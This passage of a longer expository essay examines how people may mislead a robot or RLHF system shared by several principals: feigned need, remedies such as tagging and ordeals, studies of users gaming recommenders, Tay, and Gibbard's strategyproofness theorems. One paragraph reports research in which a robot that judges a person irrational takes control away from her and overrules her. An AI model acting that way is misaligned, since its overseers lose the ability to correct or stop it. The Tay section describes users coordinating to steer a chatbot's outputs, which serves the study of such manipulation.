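Even when nobody is pretending, the robot can misjudge how much help someone needs. Suppose Ben completes six of his ten tasks in a week. He may have tried all ten and failed at four, or he may have skipped four because he doesn't care about them. Help is worth four tasks a week to him in the first case and almost nothing in the second.

The usual statistical model of human error leaves the same ambiguity. In their summer paper, Fickinger and colleagues use a version of it, exp(k·r), where r is the reward and k measures how reliably the person chooses what is best. If leaving a task undone has a reward of zero, a 60% chance of doing it means that k·r is about 0.41. A reliable person with k = 1 who values the task at 0.41 therefore behaves identically to an error-prone person with k = 0.1 who values it at 4.1, ten times as much. Fickinger and colleagues also assume that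 each person's rewards add up to one. This fixes the scale, but it gives somebody who hardly cares about anything the same stake as everyone else.

Pretenders sometimes perform too badly to be believed. Psychologists who assess claims of memory loss use questions with two possible answers. Somebody who remembers nothing, or doesn't care, will get about half of them right by guessing. With fifty questions, guessing produces 17 or fewer correct answers only about once in sixty attempts. A score that low suggests the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. However, a pretender who understands the test can answer at random.

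People who look incapable may also lose some control over the robot. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Hadfield-Menell discussed his earlier mathematical work on whether a robot should let people switch it off. He explained that, under that work, a robot should try to take control away from a person if it becomes very confident about what she wants and also thinks she may be irrational. If Ana spoils her tasks convincingly enough, such a robot might start to overrule her. It might also overrule Ben, who is not pretending and whose judgement may be good even though he drops things.

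### Total gain, the worst off and empowerment

Maximising the total and helping the worst off lead to the same choice between Ana and Ben, but to different choices when the person who is worst off would benefit little from help. Suppose Cara moves in. She completes only two of her ten tasks, and would complete three with the robot's help because it is bad at most of them. A robot that maximises the total still helps Ben, who gains four tasks a week, while one that helps the worst off helps Cara, who gains one.

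Ana also has to pretend differently under each rule. To attract the robot that maximises the total, she has to look as if she does badly alone and would do well with help, and spoiling just over two tasks is still enough. To attract the robot that helps the worst off, she has to do worse than Cara, which means spoiling more than six. Since she gains two tasks per week of help, she would gain overall only if the robot committed for at least four weeks. The second rule is harder to exploit here because somebody in the household is in much greater need, but the robot then adds only one task a week.

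People seem to favour helping the worst off. *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, a psychological study, asked participants to choose drinks for recipients with different tastes. Their choices were best explained by an attempt to make the least happy recipient as happy as possible, ahead of alternatives that included maximising total happiness and disliking inequality. A robot built to share this preference would give the people it serves a reason to seem worst off.

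Another approach is to help people according to what they can do, regardless of what they want. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a robot that calculates a number for each person's power in the current situation, combines these numbers into one, and plans its actions to keep the combined number high over time. This kind of power, also called empowerment, is roughly the range of outcomes a person can bring about. A robot that considers only this range doesn't need to know which outcome Ana prefers, so she has less to gain by lying about her tastes.

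A person may gain by seeming powerless, depending on how the robot combines each person's number of options. Suppose Ana can get into eight rooms of a building and Ben into two, and the robot can unlock four more for one of them. If it simply counts rooms, helping either is equally good. If it uses the logarithm to base 2, so that each doubling of a person's options counts the same, helping Ana adds about 0.6 and helping Ben about 1.6, so it would help Ben. Ana would then do better if the robot believed she was locked out of most of the building.

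The robot can check locks, but it usually has to infer abilities from behaviour, and a task Ana never does can look like one she can't do. In principle, empowerment separates inability from indifference, because somebody who skips a task they could do still has the power to do it. The robot could therefore judge Ana by her best performance instead of her average, since she can't fake a good one. A single success in front of the robot would then end the pretence. But this would be unfair to people whose condition varies, such as somebody with a chronic illness who can carry the shopping upstairs on some days but can't get out of bed on others.

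### What the remedies cost, and who pays

Every remedy for feigned need has drawbacks, often for people whose need is real. The table compares several rules in the example of Ana and Ben, for a two-week commitment. It shows how many more tasks each person gets done than they would without a robot, minus whatever they gave up to get its help. Where chance plays a part, the figures are averages.

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Total |
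|---|---|---|---|
| All help to the weaker performer, both honest | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| All help to the weaker performer, both strategic | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Equal shares | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Shares that shift gradually towards the weaker performer | 1.2 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Shares in proportion to tasks completed | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| Claiming help costs just over two tasks' worth of time | 0 | just under 6 | just under 6 |

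Testing people before helping them is an unreliable remedy, because pretenders can deliberately fail a test of ability, and tests designed to expose pretence sometimes give wrong results. Suppose 100 people ask for help and ten are pretending. A test that catches 80% of pretenders and wrongly accuses 10% of the others will turn away eight pretenders and nine people in real need.

The robot could instead rely on a characteristic that is hard to change. George Akerlof analysed this approach, which he called tagging, in *The Economics of "Tagging" as Applied to the Optimal Income Tax, Welfare Programs, and Manpower Planning* (1978). Suppose a state guarantees everybody a minimum income of 40% of the average, needs another 15% of average income for other spending, and pays for both with a flat tax on all earnings. The tax rate must be 40% + 15% = 55%. If the state can identify a tenth of the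 population as needy, for instance because they are old or blind, and guarantees the minimum only to them, the rate falls to 4% + 15% = 19%. The needy receive the same amount, and everyone else keeps more of their earnings and so has less reason to stop working.

A tag would work perfectly in the flat if Ben had a medical diagnosis that the robot could rely on. He would get all the help, worth eight tasks over two weeks, and Ana could not take it from him by spoiling her own tasks. If Ben had the same condition but no diagnosis, he would get nothing. Akerlof recognised that tagging can be unfair, costs money to administer, and gives people an incentive to acquire the tag.

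Even if the robot knows exactly what everyone can do, a person can get its help by refusing to work. Suppose Ana openly refuses to do any of her tasks, and the robot knows that she could complete eight. If she really won't work, helping her gets 10 + 6 = 16 tasks done, while helping Ben gets only 0 + 10 = 10. A robot that maximises the total therefore helps Ana, who then has all her tasks done and the week free. James Buchanan described this kind of conflict in *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975). A Samaritan who would rather help than not, whatever the other person does, gives that person a reason to stop working. This is a problem because Ben needs the robot too. If Ana were its only principal, letting her rest would be doing what she wants.

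Buchanan argued that the Samaritan has to commit to withholding help, even though carrying out the threat also hurts the Samaritan. Programmers can build this commitment into a robot, which will stick to it when a person would relent. That makes the threat credible, but the robot would also withhold help from someone who had stopped working because of an illness it had not detected.

Giving everyone the same help, whatever their need, removes the reason to pretend. When the interviewer asked how a very powerful AI system should combine people's values, Hadfield-Menell said he would try to devote "equal optimization effort towards every individual". In the flat, the robot would do five of each person's tasks. The total result is no better than in the contest, and Ben, who needs the robot more, gets four tasks instead of the six he could expect from competing. Giving everyone the same number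 of urgent claims has a similar drawback, because people with the most emergencies run out first.

The robot can do better than equal shares if it responds only gradually to differences in performance. Suppose it starts by doing five tasks for each flatmate, then does one more for the weaker performer and one fewer for the stronger for every task by which their results differ. If both are honest, it does seven of Ben's tasks and three of Ana's each week. Because Ben would complete 60% of his tasks himself, each one the robot takes over is worth 0.4 of a task to him. Spoiling a task therefore gains him only 0.8 of a task over two weeks, less than the one he loses. Ana would gain only 0.4, so honest work is a dominant strategy for both.

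This has the highest total of the remedies in the table, but it gives Ben slightly less than the contest would. It also works less well for people in greater need. Someone who completed only two tasks in ten would gain 1.6 for every task they spoiled, so the robot would have to respond even more weakly to differences in performance to keep that person honest.

The robot can also give more help to people who do more themselves. If it divides its ten tasks in proportion to what each flatmate completed, neither has any reason to hold back, but Ana gets more help than Ben and the total is lower than with equal shares. Someone who could not complete any tasks would get no help. Rewarding effort instead of results would be fairer to Ben, but effort is hard to observe, and a person who has to rest because of pain may look idle.

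Finally, the robot can make help unpleasant or time-consuming to claim. Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982) that ordeals such as queues and tedious application procedures can direct help to those who need it most, because people who would gain little don't bother to apply. Suppose Ana and Ben must queue for the robot, and it tosses a coin if both turn up. The robot is worth four tasks to Ana, so if Ben queues, she can expect to gain only two on average. A queue that takes just over two tasks' worth of time therefore keeps her away. Ben gets the robot, but he loses as much by queuing as he would have lost on average through the contest.

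An ordeal works better if it is harder on pretenders than on people in need. If Ana has a demanding job and Ben has free afternoons, queueing may be very little trouble for him. But the needs that bring people to a robot often make ordeals harder too. If Ben has trouble standing, queueing might be as bad for him as losing the robot's help with five tasks. An even chance of getting the robot is worth only four tasks to him, so he would stay away if he expected Ana to be there. Application procedures that require people to prove how little they can do would also bring back the embarrassment that made some participants in *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* unwilling to ask another person for help.

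## What is known about how people behave

The models assume that people see how their behaviour affects what a machine learns, and that they will mislead it if they benefit from doing so. Experiments support the first assumption fairly well. The evidence for the second is less direct, because it comes mostly from people who had a machine to themselves or who played against one for money.

### Clicking with the algorithm in mind

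Music and video services choose what to show people based on what they clicked on before, which gives users a reason to consider how their clicks will affect later recommendations. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether they do, using a music player built for the study. They recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657, following a plan they had registered in advance. Everyone listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip them. The player picked songs at random whatever people did, so differences between groups had to come from what the researchers told them. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the player would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and gave a third no information.

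The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the second. The second group also used the like and dislike buttons less than the uninformed group, although its instructions never mentioned them. This makes it less likely that people were just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers also promised half of all participants personal recommendations at the end. Those people liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the others and skipped through the music faster. The promise had a larger effect on frequent users of music services (4.7 more songs) than on occasional users (1.5 more).

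These are large differences for a few words of instruction. However, pressing a button more often because the machine responds to it is not lying. It is closer to Ana's choice to make a paperclip so that her robot would understand her. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they loved the band and wanted more punk music, so the click misstated their opinion of the song but gave the player accurate information about their taste. Cen and colleagues could not tell how many participants behaved strategically, and they did not test whether doing so gets people better recommendations.

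They also asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to an algorithm or hide things from it in daily life. About 47% clearly described doing so, 28% did not, and the other answers were ambiguous. ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten sessions. The 47% figure is a rough estimate because its standard deviation was 19 percentage points.

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports similar results from a smaller survey of 100 American TikTok users, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Around 60% said that they act to influence which videos they will see later. Some watched videos to the end only because the videos belonged to the right category, and others hid an interest in religion or hiking. The survey also asked which of several videos people would watch if they wanted to see less about make-up.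 Most chose American football or weightlifting, and more than half explained such choices by what men and women typically watch. People evidently act on their own theories of how the system learns, and these theories may be wrong.

In both studies people were mostly trying to get better recommendations for themselves, with little harm to anybody else. Other users can still affect how a person behaves. Haupt and colleagues analyse a mathematical model in which a platform assumes that clicks reflect users' real preferences and uses them to guess what kind of user each person is. Members of a minority then gain by exaggerating how much they differ from the majority. They watch minority content they don't enjoy and may avoid popular content they like. The platform's interests in the model match each user's exactly, so people can have a reason to distort their behaviour even without a conflict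 of interest. Some of the survey answers fit this prediction, but the survey did not test it.

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), by contrast, expects users to behave mostly non-strategically, arguing that they rarely consider how the whole system would respond and that manipulation takes mental effort. This is an expectation rather than a measurement, and the music experiment is evidence against a strong version of it. But the argument about effort is somewhat persuasive for more elaborate attacks, because working out a demonstration that offsets everybody else's takes much more thought than pressing a button that the instructions have just mentioned.

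### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

People who would hesitate to cheat a flatmate might have fewer scruples about cheating a robot. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments on a related question, with nearly 2,000 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. In one experiment, which used the Trust game, the first player could end the game, giving both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chose between 70 points for each of them and 100 points for herself with nothing for her partner. Each point was worth two cents. Some participants played with another person and others with an AI system, which the researchers described as under development to reason like a human.

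The table gives the share of participants who cooperated in each of the main games.

| Game | With a person | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, final decision | 43% | 22% |

Participants expected the AI system to cooperate about as often as a person would, so distrust does not explain why they cooperated less with it. The difference was largest for second players in the Trust game, who already knew that their partner had cooperated and could profit by not cooperating in return. In the stag hunt, where a player who lets down a cooperative partner gets fewer points than by cooperating, the difference was not statistically significant. People therefore seem to have wanted the extra points and not merely to beat a machine.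 In the Reciprocity game, the partner takes a risk that can only benefit the participant. Participants who then kept everything felt much less guilty if the partner was an AI system.

These results are hard to apply to a shared robot because the AI system had no use for its points, whereas Ben loses if Ana misleads the household robot. If she sees this as cheating Ben, the figures for human partners are the better guide, but she may think only of the robot. Some of the repeat experiments came slightly closer to this situation by telling participants that the AI system earned money for an institution. Participants still took advantage of it in the Trust game. But Ben is a person, not an institution, and Karpus and colleagues say that further studies should examine cases in which the machine's payoff matters to a particular person.

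The tendency is also not universal. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 Americans from the earlier work. The Japanese participants cooperated with AI systems as much as with people and felt similarly about exploiting either. The researchers had predicted that people in Japan would also take advantage of machines, though possibly less than Americans.

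People's willingness to cooperate also depends on how the machine behaves. In a preregistered experiment with 1,152 participants, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) had people play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, exchanging messages with a new partner in each round. Some of the partners were AI agents based on language models. People cooperated less with agents that consistently cooperated than with other people, by about half a standard deviation. With "fair" agents, which balanced the common interest against a slight preference for their own and occasionally broke their promises, the gap was only about a tenth of a standard deviation and not statistically significant. A robot that only maximises its principals' welfare resembles the consistently cooperative agent, because it asks for nothing and never retaliates.

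The broken promises are also the closest thing to lying in these experiments. Participants often agreed in their messages to cooperate and then did not, and they did this more often with each of the three kinds of AI agent than with other people. These promises were about what participants would do next, whereas a person who misleads a shared robot lies about what she likes or can do, which is much harder to check.

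Self-interest may not fully explain how people behave towards AI systems. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people made decisions that lowered payoffs in all five games when their partner was an AI system. One was a coordination game, in which players normally gain by working together and can take little from their partner.

### Less effort beside a robot

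Someone who works below her ability so that a robot will help her may look much like someone who eases off because others will do the work. Psychologists call the second behaviour social loafing, which means making less effort on a shared task than one would alone. It is well documented in human groups. *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* found that average individual effort in the largest teams was roughly 30% below that of people working independently. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* reviews earlier research and reports that people may loaf less if they believe somebody is monitoring their personal performance.

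There is less evidence about robots. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Half of them worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot arm had supposedly already marked the defects, although the researchers had prepared the marks. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session but left out five defects in the last quarter. On average, students in the robot group found 3.3 of those five, while those who worked alone found 4.2.

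The two groups spent equally long on the boards, inspected about the same area and reported similar effort. Cymek and colleagues therefore suggest that the students beside the robot kept searching but paid less attention to what they saw. The finding is fragile because it rests on 42 students and five defects. The published p-value of 0.029 also appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would put it just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In an earlier experiment that they describe, people filled gift bags with cotton balls, alone or with a partner. The experiment found no loss of performance beside a robot, though those working with one tended to report less effort.

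Even solid evidence of loafing would not show that people feign need. People who loaf ease off because they already have help, whereas people who feign need hold back before the robot has decided whom to help. The students had nothing to gain by missing a defect, since the robot would not have done more for them. A robot that estimates ability while it is helping could still mistake loafing for a lack of skill. Ana would then seem to need more help than she does, even though she had not tried to deceive anyone.

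### Tay

The best-known case of people steering a learning system together is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot, which the company released on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours a group of pranksters had trained it to mix racist comments into its conversation. Fickinger and colleagues identify three separate problems:

- **Manipulable inputs.** Tay did not learn from ordinary conversations recorded elsewhere. It learned from people who knew that they were talking to a system they could influence.
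- **Users at odds with the maker.** Microsoft mainly wanted Tay to imitate a normal person, while its users mainly wanted entertainment.
- **Users at odds with each other.** The pranksters wanted offensive entertainment, which other users did not. They got their way by sending extremely racist messages, and by sending a great many of them.

The extreme messages correspond to the exaggerated demonstrations that shift an average. The number of messages has no counterpart in the formal version of the multi-principal game, where each of the N people gives only one demonstration. On Twitter, a few people could have the influence of many by writing more often. A household robot that learned from every remark without tracking who spoke would likewise give the most weight to whoever talked to it most.

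Tay shows that some people will organise to steer a system when sending messages takes almost no effort. But it is a single incident without a comparison group, so it is weak evidence of how common such people are. The pranksters were also closer to saboteurs than to Ana, since they could amuse themselves for a day and leave, while she has to live with what the robot learns.

### Why people might stay honest

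In a common test of honesty, people roll a die in private and receive more money the higher the number they report. Researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but they can compare the group's reports with what fair dice would produce. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 studies of this general kind in *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019) and found that, on average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. A model in which everybody lies whenever it pays therefore overestimates how much most people lie.

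This is only partly reassuring for a shared robot. In the example with eleven labellers, one liar ruined the result for the other ten. A false report about a die is plainly a lie, but a person who says she "really can't stand" a room at 20 degrees may feel she is only being emphatic, and the die experiments do not show whether the same reluctance would stop her.

Most people are also limited strategists. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), the economist Rosemarie Nagel asked players to choose a number from 0 to 100 and gave a prize to whoever came closest to two thirds of the average. Everyone has a reason to go below the average, so following this reasoning to the end leads to 0. In the first round, choices averaged about 37, which suggests that players thought only a step or two ahead. One step is enough to see that asking for 14 degrees makes a room colder. The contest between Ana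 and Ben, in which each has to outguess the other, requires much more reasoning. If people mislead robots, they will probably use simple exaggeration and often misjudge how much they need.

Housemates and colleagues also meet again, unlike the strangers in one-round games. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, participants played repeatedly with a preprogrammed partner. Their odds of cooperating were about 2.5 times as high with a partner that copied their previous move (tit for tat) as with one that chose at random. With a partner that always cooperated, the odds were about 2.3 times as high as with the random one. Both differences grew over time. So people who keep dealing with the same generous partner do not necessarily exploit it.

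However, players in these games see what their partner has done. Ben may notice that the flat is cold without knowing what Ana told the robot. He could hardly hold her to account unless the robot let him see her reports, which would give her less privacy. Feigned need may be easier to spot at home, where Ben might see Ana carry the shopping upstairs when the robot is out.

### The missing experiments

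None of these experiments had two people with conflicting wishes share a robot that learned from both. They therefore leave open whether people will mislead a machine when someone they know would lose out, and whether acting through a robot makes this easier. They also do not test whether paid annotators skew their comparisons to push a language model towards their own opinions.

The largest gap in the research is whether people deliberately feign need to get help from a robot. The loafing experiments offered no reward for poor performance, and in the economic games nobody could gain by seeming less able. A fairly simple experiment could test this directly. Participants would be paired, and each would work alone on a set of paid tasks. A robot would then take over the tasks of whoever had completed fewer. In a comparison group, a coin toss would decide who got the robot. If people in the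 first group did worse than the comparison group in the observed round, but could do just as well in private, they would be feigning need.

Such an experiment could also vary how long the robot stays with the person it chooses, to test the prediction from the example of Ana and Ben that people pretend more when it stays longer.

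## What rules based only on reports can and cannot achieve

If nobody could gain by misleading a shared robot, it would matter much less how many people are willing to try. A rule for setting a thermostat can achieve this. For choices in general, however, the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that the only such rules are ones few groups would accept. His theorems cover any robot that learns only from reports, or from demonstrations that people can fake at no loss to themselves.

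### Gibbard's theorems

Suppose a group has to choose among three or more outcomes, and its members may have any preferences about them. Gibbard showed that either one person always gets their way, or somebody sometimes has to guess what the others will do before deciding how to act.

The exact version, in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), applies to what Gibbard called a game form, which gives each person a set of possible actions and assigns an outcome to every combination of actions. The actions can be ballots, bids or anything else. Gibbard proved that if at least three outcomes can occur, and each person has a dominant strategy for every ranking of the outcomes she might have, then one person must be a dictator, who for each possible outcome has an action that brings it about whatever the others do. The economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a version for ranked ballots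 in 1975. The theorem does not apply when there are only two outcomes, and a simple majority vote then gives nobody a reason to lie.

The proof starts by turning every game form into a vote. If each person has a dominant strategy for each ranking, a robot could ask people for their rankings and carry out those strategies for them. Nobody could gain by giving a false ranking, so the proof only has to cover strategyproof voting rules. Gibbard then used Kenneth Arrow's earlier theorem about combining rankings, but a shorter argument shows why such a rule needs a dictator.

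Suppose Ana and Ben vote on curry, pasta and soup under a strategyproof rule that allows any of the three to win. If both rank the same dinner first, it must win. Ana's menu is the set of dinners she can get by changing her own ranking while Ben's stays the same. The rule must give her the dinner she likes best on this menu, or she would gain by lying. If Ben ranks curry first, curry is on her menu, because it wins if she ranks it first too.

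If Ben ranks curry first, soup second and pasta last, a strategyproof rule cannot offer Ana a menu of only curry and pasta. Suppose she ranks soup first, pasta second and curry last. She would get pasta, and Ben would do better to claim that soup is his favourite, because soup would then win. Similar arguments rule out every menu except curry alone and all three dinners, and show that Ana must get the same kind of menu whatever Ben reports. Ben is the dictator if her menu is always just his favourite, and Ana is the dictator if it is always all three dinners.

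Allowing rules to involve chance makes slightly more strategyproof rules possible. In *Manipulation of Schemes That Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) and *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978), Gibbard proved that a strategyproof rule involving chance amounts to a lottery over simpler rules, each of which is either a duple or unilateral. A duple has the same two possible outcomes whatever people report. Under a unilateral rule, only one person's report matters, and that person chooses from a fixed set of outcomes or lotteries.

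The best-known example is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and does what that person wants. If there are at least three outcomes, it is the only strategyproof rule that never chooses an outcome when everybody prefers another.

Another lottery would have stopped Ana from burying curry in the earlier example with four dinners and three flatmates. The robot draws a flatmate and a pair of dinners at random, and serves whichever of the two that flatmate says she prefers. Each dinner's chance of being served is proportional to its Borda count: 8 in 18 for curry, 7 in 18 for pasta and 3 in 18 for soup. Burying curry could only hurt Ana, by getting her soup or salad when she would rather have curry. But the flat would have soup one evening in six on average, although everybody prefers both curry and pasta to soup.

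### Demonstrations as votes

Gibbard's theorems say nothing about what the actions are, so Fickinger and colleagues could apply them to robots by treating each demonstration as a vote. If a task has finitely many states, actions and steps, there is a finite list of possible trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions. Each person votes by demonstrating one trajectory, and the outcome is the trajectory that the robot then carries out. The procedure g that links the two is therefore a game form. If it gives everyone a dominant strategy, it must be a lottery over duples and unilateral rules. (The 1978 theorem disregards demonstrations that would be dominant only for exceptional preferences, such as exact indifference between two trajectories.)

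This conclusion depends on three assumptions:

- People may have any preferences about what the robot does.
- Nobody pays or receives money.
- Misleading the robot costs nothing, so that β is zero.

In their summer paper, Fickinger and colleagues state that the result for rules without chance also holds when people put a small enough weight on their own demonstrations. The traditional remedy in economics is payments, while their own proposal, collegial mechanisms, relies on people losing more when they mislead the robot. The researchers decided against restricting preferences because real tasks often have several good solutions with worse ones in between. Somebody might like the robot to vacuum early in the morning or late in the evening, but not at noon.

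The assumption of unrestricted preferences is a strong one, because in the formal model a person's reward for a trajectory is the sum of her rewards for its steps, which can rule out some preferences. Suppose a robot decides each evening whether to switch on the lights, the heating and the music. Three flatmates each demonstrate an evening, and the robot copies the majority on each switch. There are eight possible outcomes and no dictator. Yet if each flatmate's reward is the sum of a separate amount for each switch, demonstrating what she wants is a dominant strategy. Her choice about the lights, for example, affects the outcome only when the other two disagree about them, and in that case the robot does what she demonstrated.

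The example is consistent with Gibbard's theorem, which applies when people can have any preferences about the eight outcomes. If Ana wanted music only when the lights were off, her best demonstration would depend on what she expected the others to show. The formal model allows such preferences when the state includes what the robot has already done, as it usually would in a home. Still, the example suggests looking for better rules in tasks that divide into parts that people care about separately.

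### The price of guaranteed honesty

Kleine Buening and colleagues extended the argument to RLHF and calculated how much total welfare can be lost by giving labellers no reason to lie. They give each output its own feature, so that a labeller's weights can express any ranking. A labeller's favourite output is worth 1 to her, her second choice just under 1, and the rest almost nothing. A strategyproof RLHF method would then work as a strategyproof voting rule, and Gibbard's theorems would apply to it. They conclude that any such method can fall to 1/N of the best total welfare, however much data it has. The version they presented at NeurIPS in 2025 keeps this bound.

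In an invented example, ten people share a robot that cooks one dinner for all of them. Each person has a favourite dish that is worth 1 to that person and 0 to everyone else, and a stew is worth 0.99 to each of them. Cooking the stew gives a total value of 9.9. A robot that cooks a random person's favourite, or always obeys the same person, achieves a total of 1. As the stew's value to each person approaches 1, the ratio of the smaller total to the larger approaches one tenth.

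A rule limited to one pair of dinners might happen to include the stew. The proof therefore adds many possible compromises, only one of which is any good, so a rule built from fixed pairs will seldom include the right one.

However, the proof published in March 2025 has a gap for rules that use chance. It covers only mixtures of dictatorships and duples, but Gibbard's theorem also allows other unilateral rules. For instance, the robot could pick a person at random, ask for their two favourite dinners and toss a coin between them. Naming the true favourites is a dominant strategy. In the example, the robot would cook the stew half the time and achieve about 5.5 on average, which is 55% of the best total rather than 10%.

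A larger example shows that the bound of 1/N is right for rules that use chance, provided that the robot has many possible outcomes. If each person has 99 private favourites instead of one, all worth slightly more to them than the stew, the coin-toss rule never selects the stew. A rule that chose evenly among a person's top hundred dinners would select it one time in a hundred and average a total of about 1.1. No unilateral rule does better unless it happens to favour the stew by name, because people will not give a dinner they like less a greater chance than one they like more. With still more private favourites, the ratio again approaches one tenth.

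Random dictatorship can fall to this bound but not below it, if everyone values their favourite outcome at 1 and no outcome at less than 0. The total value is then always at least 1, and no outcome can give more than N.

Random dictatorship can do badly when some people have much more at stake than others. Suppose nine of the ten people gain 1 each when the robot vacuums at night, while the tenth wakes up and loses 100. The total is −91 on nights with vacuuming and 0 on the others. Under random dictatorship the robot vacuums nine nights out of ten, for an average of −81.9, which is worse than the −45.5 from tossing a coin. Under majority vote, which is also strategyproof because there are only two outcomes, it vacuums every night. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship guarantees no share of the best possible welfare, and they trace the worst cases to conflicts between a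 few people's strong preference and most people's weak one.

They also show that the loss is small if people's preferences are close to the average. They calculated the loss using recorded human choices in four areas: kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare in all four, and less where majorities were larger. In the kidney and food data, people disagreed mostly about how much each factor mattered, and less about whether more or less of it was better. The calculations assume that the recorded choices were honest, so they measure how much welfare a strategyproof rule would lose but not how much lying it would prevent.

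Random dictatorship, pooled RLHF and a system that maximised total welfare would each have left some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers worse off than if the system had chosen at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues can prevent this by setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone, though this lowers the average. But the system would have to rely on people's own answers to decide who needs protection. The same reliance makes MaxMin-RLHF open to manipulation, so a minimum probably also tempts people to answer untruthfully.

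A developer who wanted a random dictatorship would not need to train a separate model for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, if rewards are linear, a single model whose answers vary at random can match the dictatorship's average results exactly or as closely as desired. Pooled RLHF is a random dictatorship under the conditions that make it strategyproof, provided each annotator's share of the answers is the same for every question. That share is the annotator's chance of being the dictator. The developer has to fix the shares in advance, because otherwise people could gain influence by answering more often, as Tay's pranksters did by sending more messages.

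### One thermostat, three favourites

Preferences about temperature are much simpler than preferences about dinner. Most people have one favourite temperature and like others less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. When everyone's preferences are single-peaked, a rule can be strategyproof, take everyone's report into account and involve no chance.

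In an invented example, Ana's favourite temperature is 18 degrees, Ben's is 20 and Cara's is 25, and the thermostat accepts reports from 15 to 30. As before, each person's loss is the square of the difference between the actual temperature and their favourite. If the robot averages honest reports, it sets 21 degrees. But each person can gain by exaggerating, as in the example with two flatmates. If Ana reports 15 and Cara 30, Ben can get exactly 20 by reporting 15, and these three reports form a Nash equilibrium.

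The robot could instead set the median, which is the middle report when they are in order.

| Rule | Reports (Ana, Ben, Cara) | Temperature | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, everyone honest | 18, 20, 25 | 21 | 26 |
| Average, everyone strategic | 15, 15, 30 | 20 | 29 |
| Median, everyone honest | 18, 20, 25 | 20 | 29 |

Under the median rule, nobody can gain by lying. If Ana reports 15, the middle report is still 20. If she reports more than 20, the temperature goes up, which is worse for her. The same is true for Cara in the other direction, and Ben already has his favourite. Ana and Cara cannot gain by conspiring either, because any change that pleases one of them displeases the other.

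When Ben reports 20 and Cara 25, Ana can bring about any temperature from 20 to 25 under either rule. This range is her menu, and she would like 20 best. An honest report gets her 20 under the median but 21 under the average, so averaging fails because she can do better by misreporting. Wojtowicz and colleagues use menus as a general test, following Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg. A rule is strategyproof exactly when each person's honest report gets them the best item on a menu that depends only on the others' reports.

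Averaging and the median lead to the same temperature here by coincidence. If the favourites were 16, 17 and 18, the median would be 17. Under averaging, the two people who like it cooler would report 15, and the third could get exactly 18 by reporting 24. The economist Hervé Moulin described the whole family of median rules in *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980), including rules that add fixed votes to those of the members. When people report strategically, averaging gives the same result as the median rule with fixed votes at 20 and 25. A robot using that rule could therefore reach the same temperature from honest reports, whereas a robot that averages records false favourites.

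The extra loss from using the median is modest compared with the 1/N bound. The median never differs from the average by more than one standard deviation, so the total squared loss under the median is at most twice the smallest possible. In the flat, the loss is 29 and the smallest possible is 26.

However, the median does not depend on how strongly people feel. Suppose Cara has a medical condition that makes every loss ten times as serious for her. The total loss is then 254 at the median of 20 degrees, but 62 at the best temperature, 24 degrees. A robot that gave extra weight to anyone who claimed such a condition would bring back the incentive to feign need.

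### A median for RLHF

The Pessimistic Median of MLEs, the method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose, applies a median to the weights that people attach to features. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights under which a person's answers would have been most probable. There are N people, each of whom answers n comparisons, and d features. The method has five steps:

1. Estimate each person's weights separately from that person's answers.
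2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate, containing all the weights that are reasonably compatible with the answers. More answers make the set smaller.
3. Pick one set of weights from each person's confidence set and take the median for each feature separately. Repeat this for every possible way of picking, and collect all the resulting medians.
4. For each policy the system could adopt, calculate its welfare under whichever of these medians is worst for it.
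5. Choose the policy whose worst case is best.

An invented example with one feature shows the effect of the caution in the last two steps. Three labellers judge answers whose formality the policy can set anywhere from −1 to 1. Their estimated weights on formality are −0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. If each estimate could be wrong by up to 0.1, the median weight lies between 0.2 and 0.4. This range is entirely positive, so the policy sets formality to 1. If each estimate could be wrong by up to 0.4, the median lies between −0.1 and 0.7. Either more or less formality might then do harm, so the policy sets it to 0.

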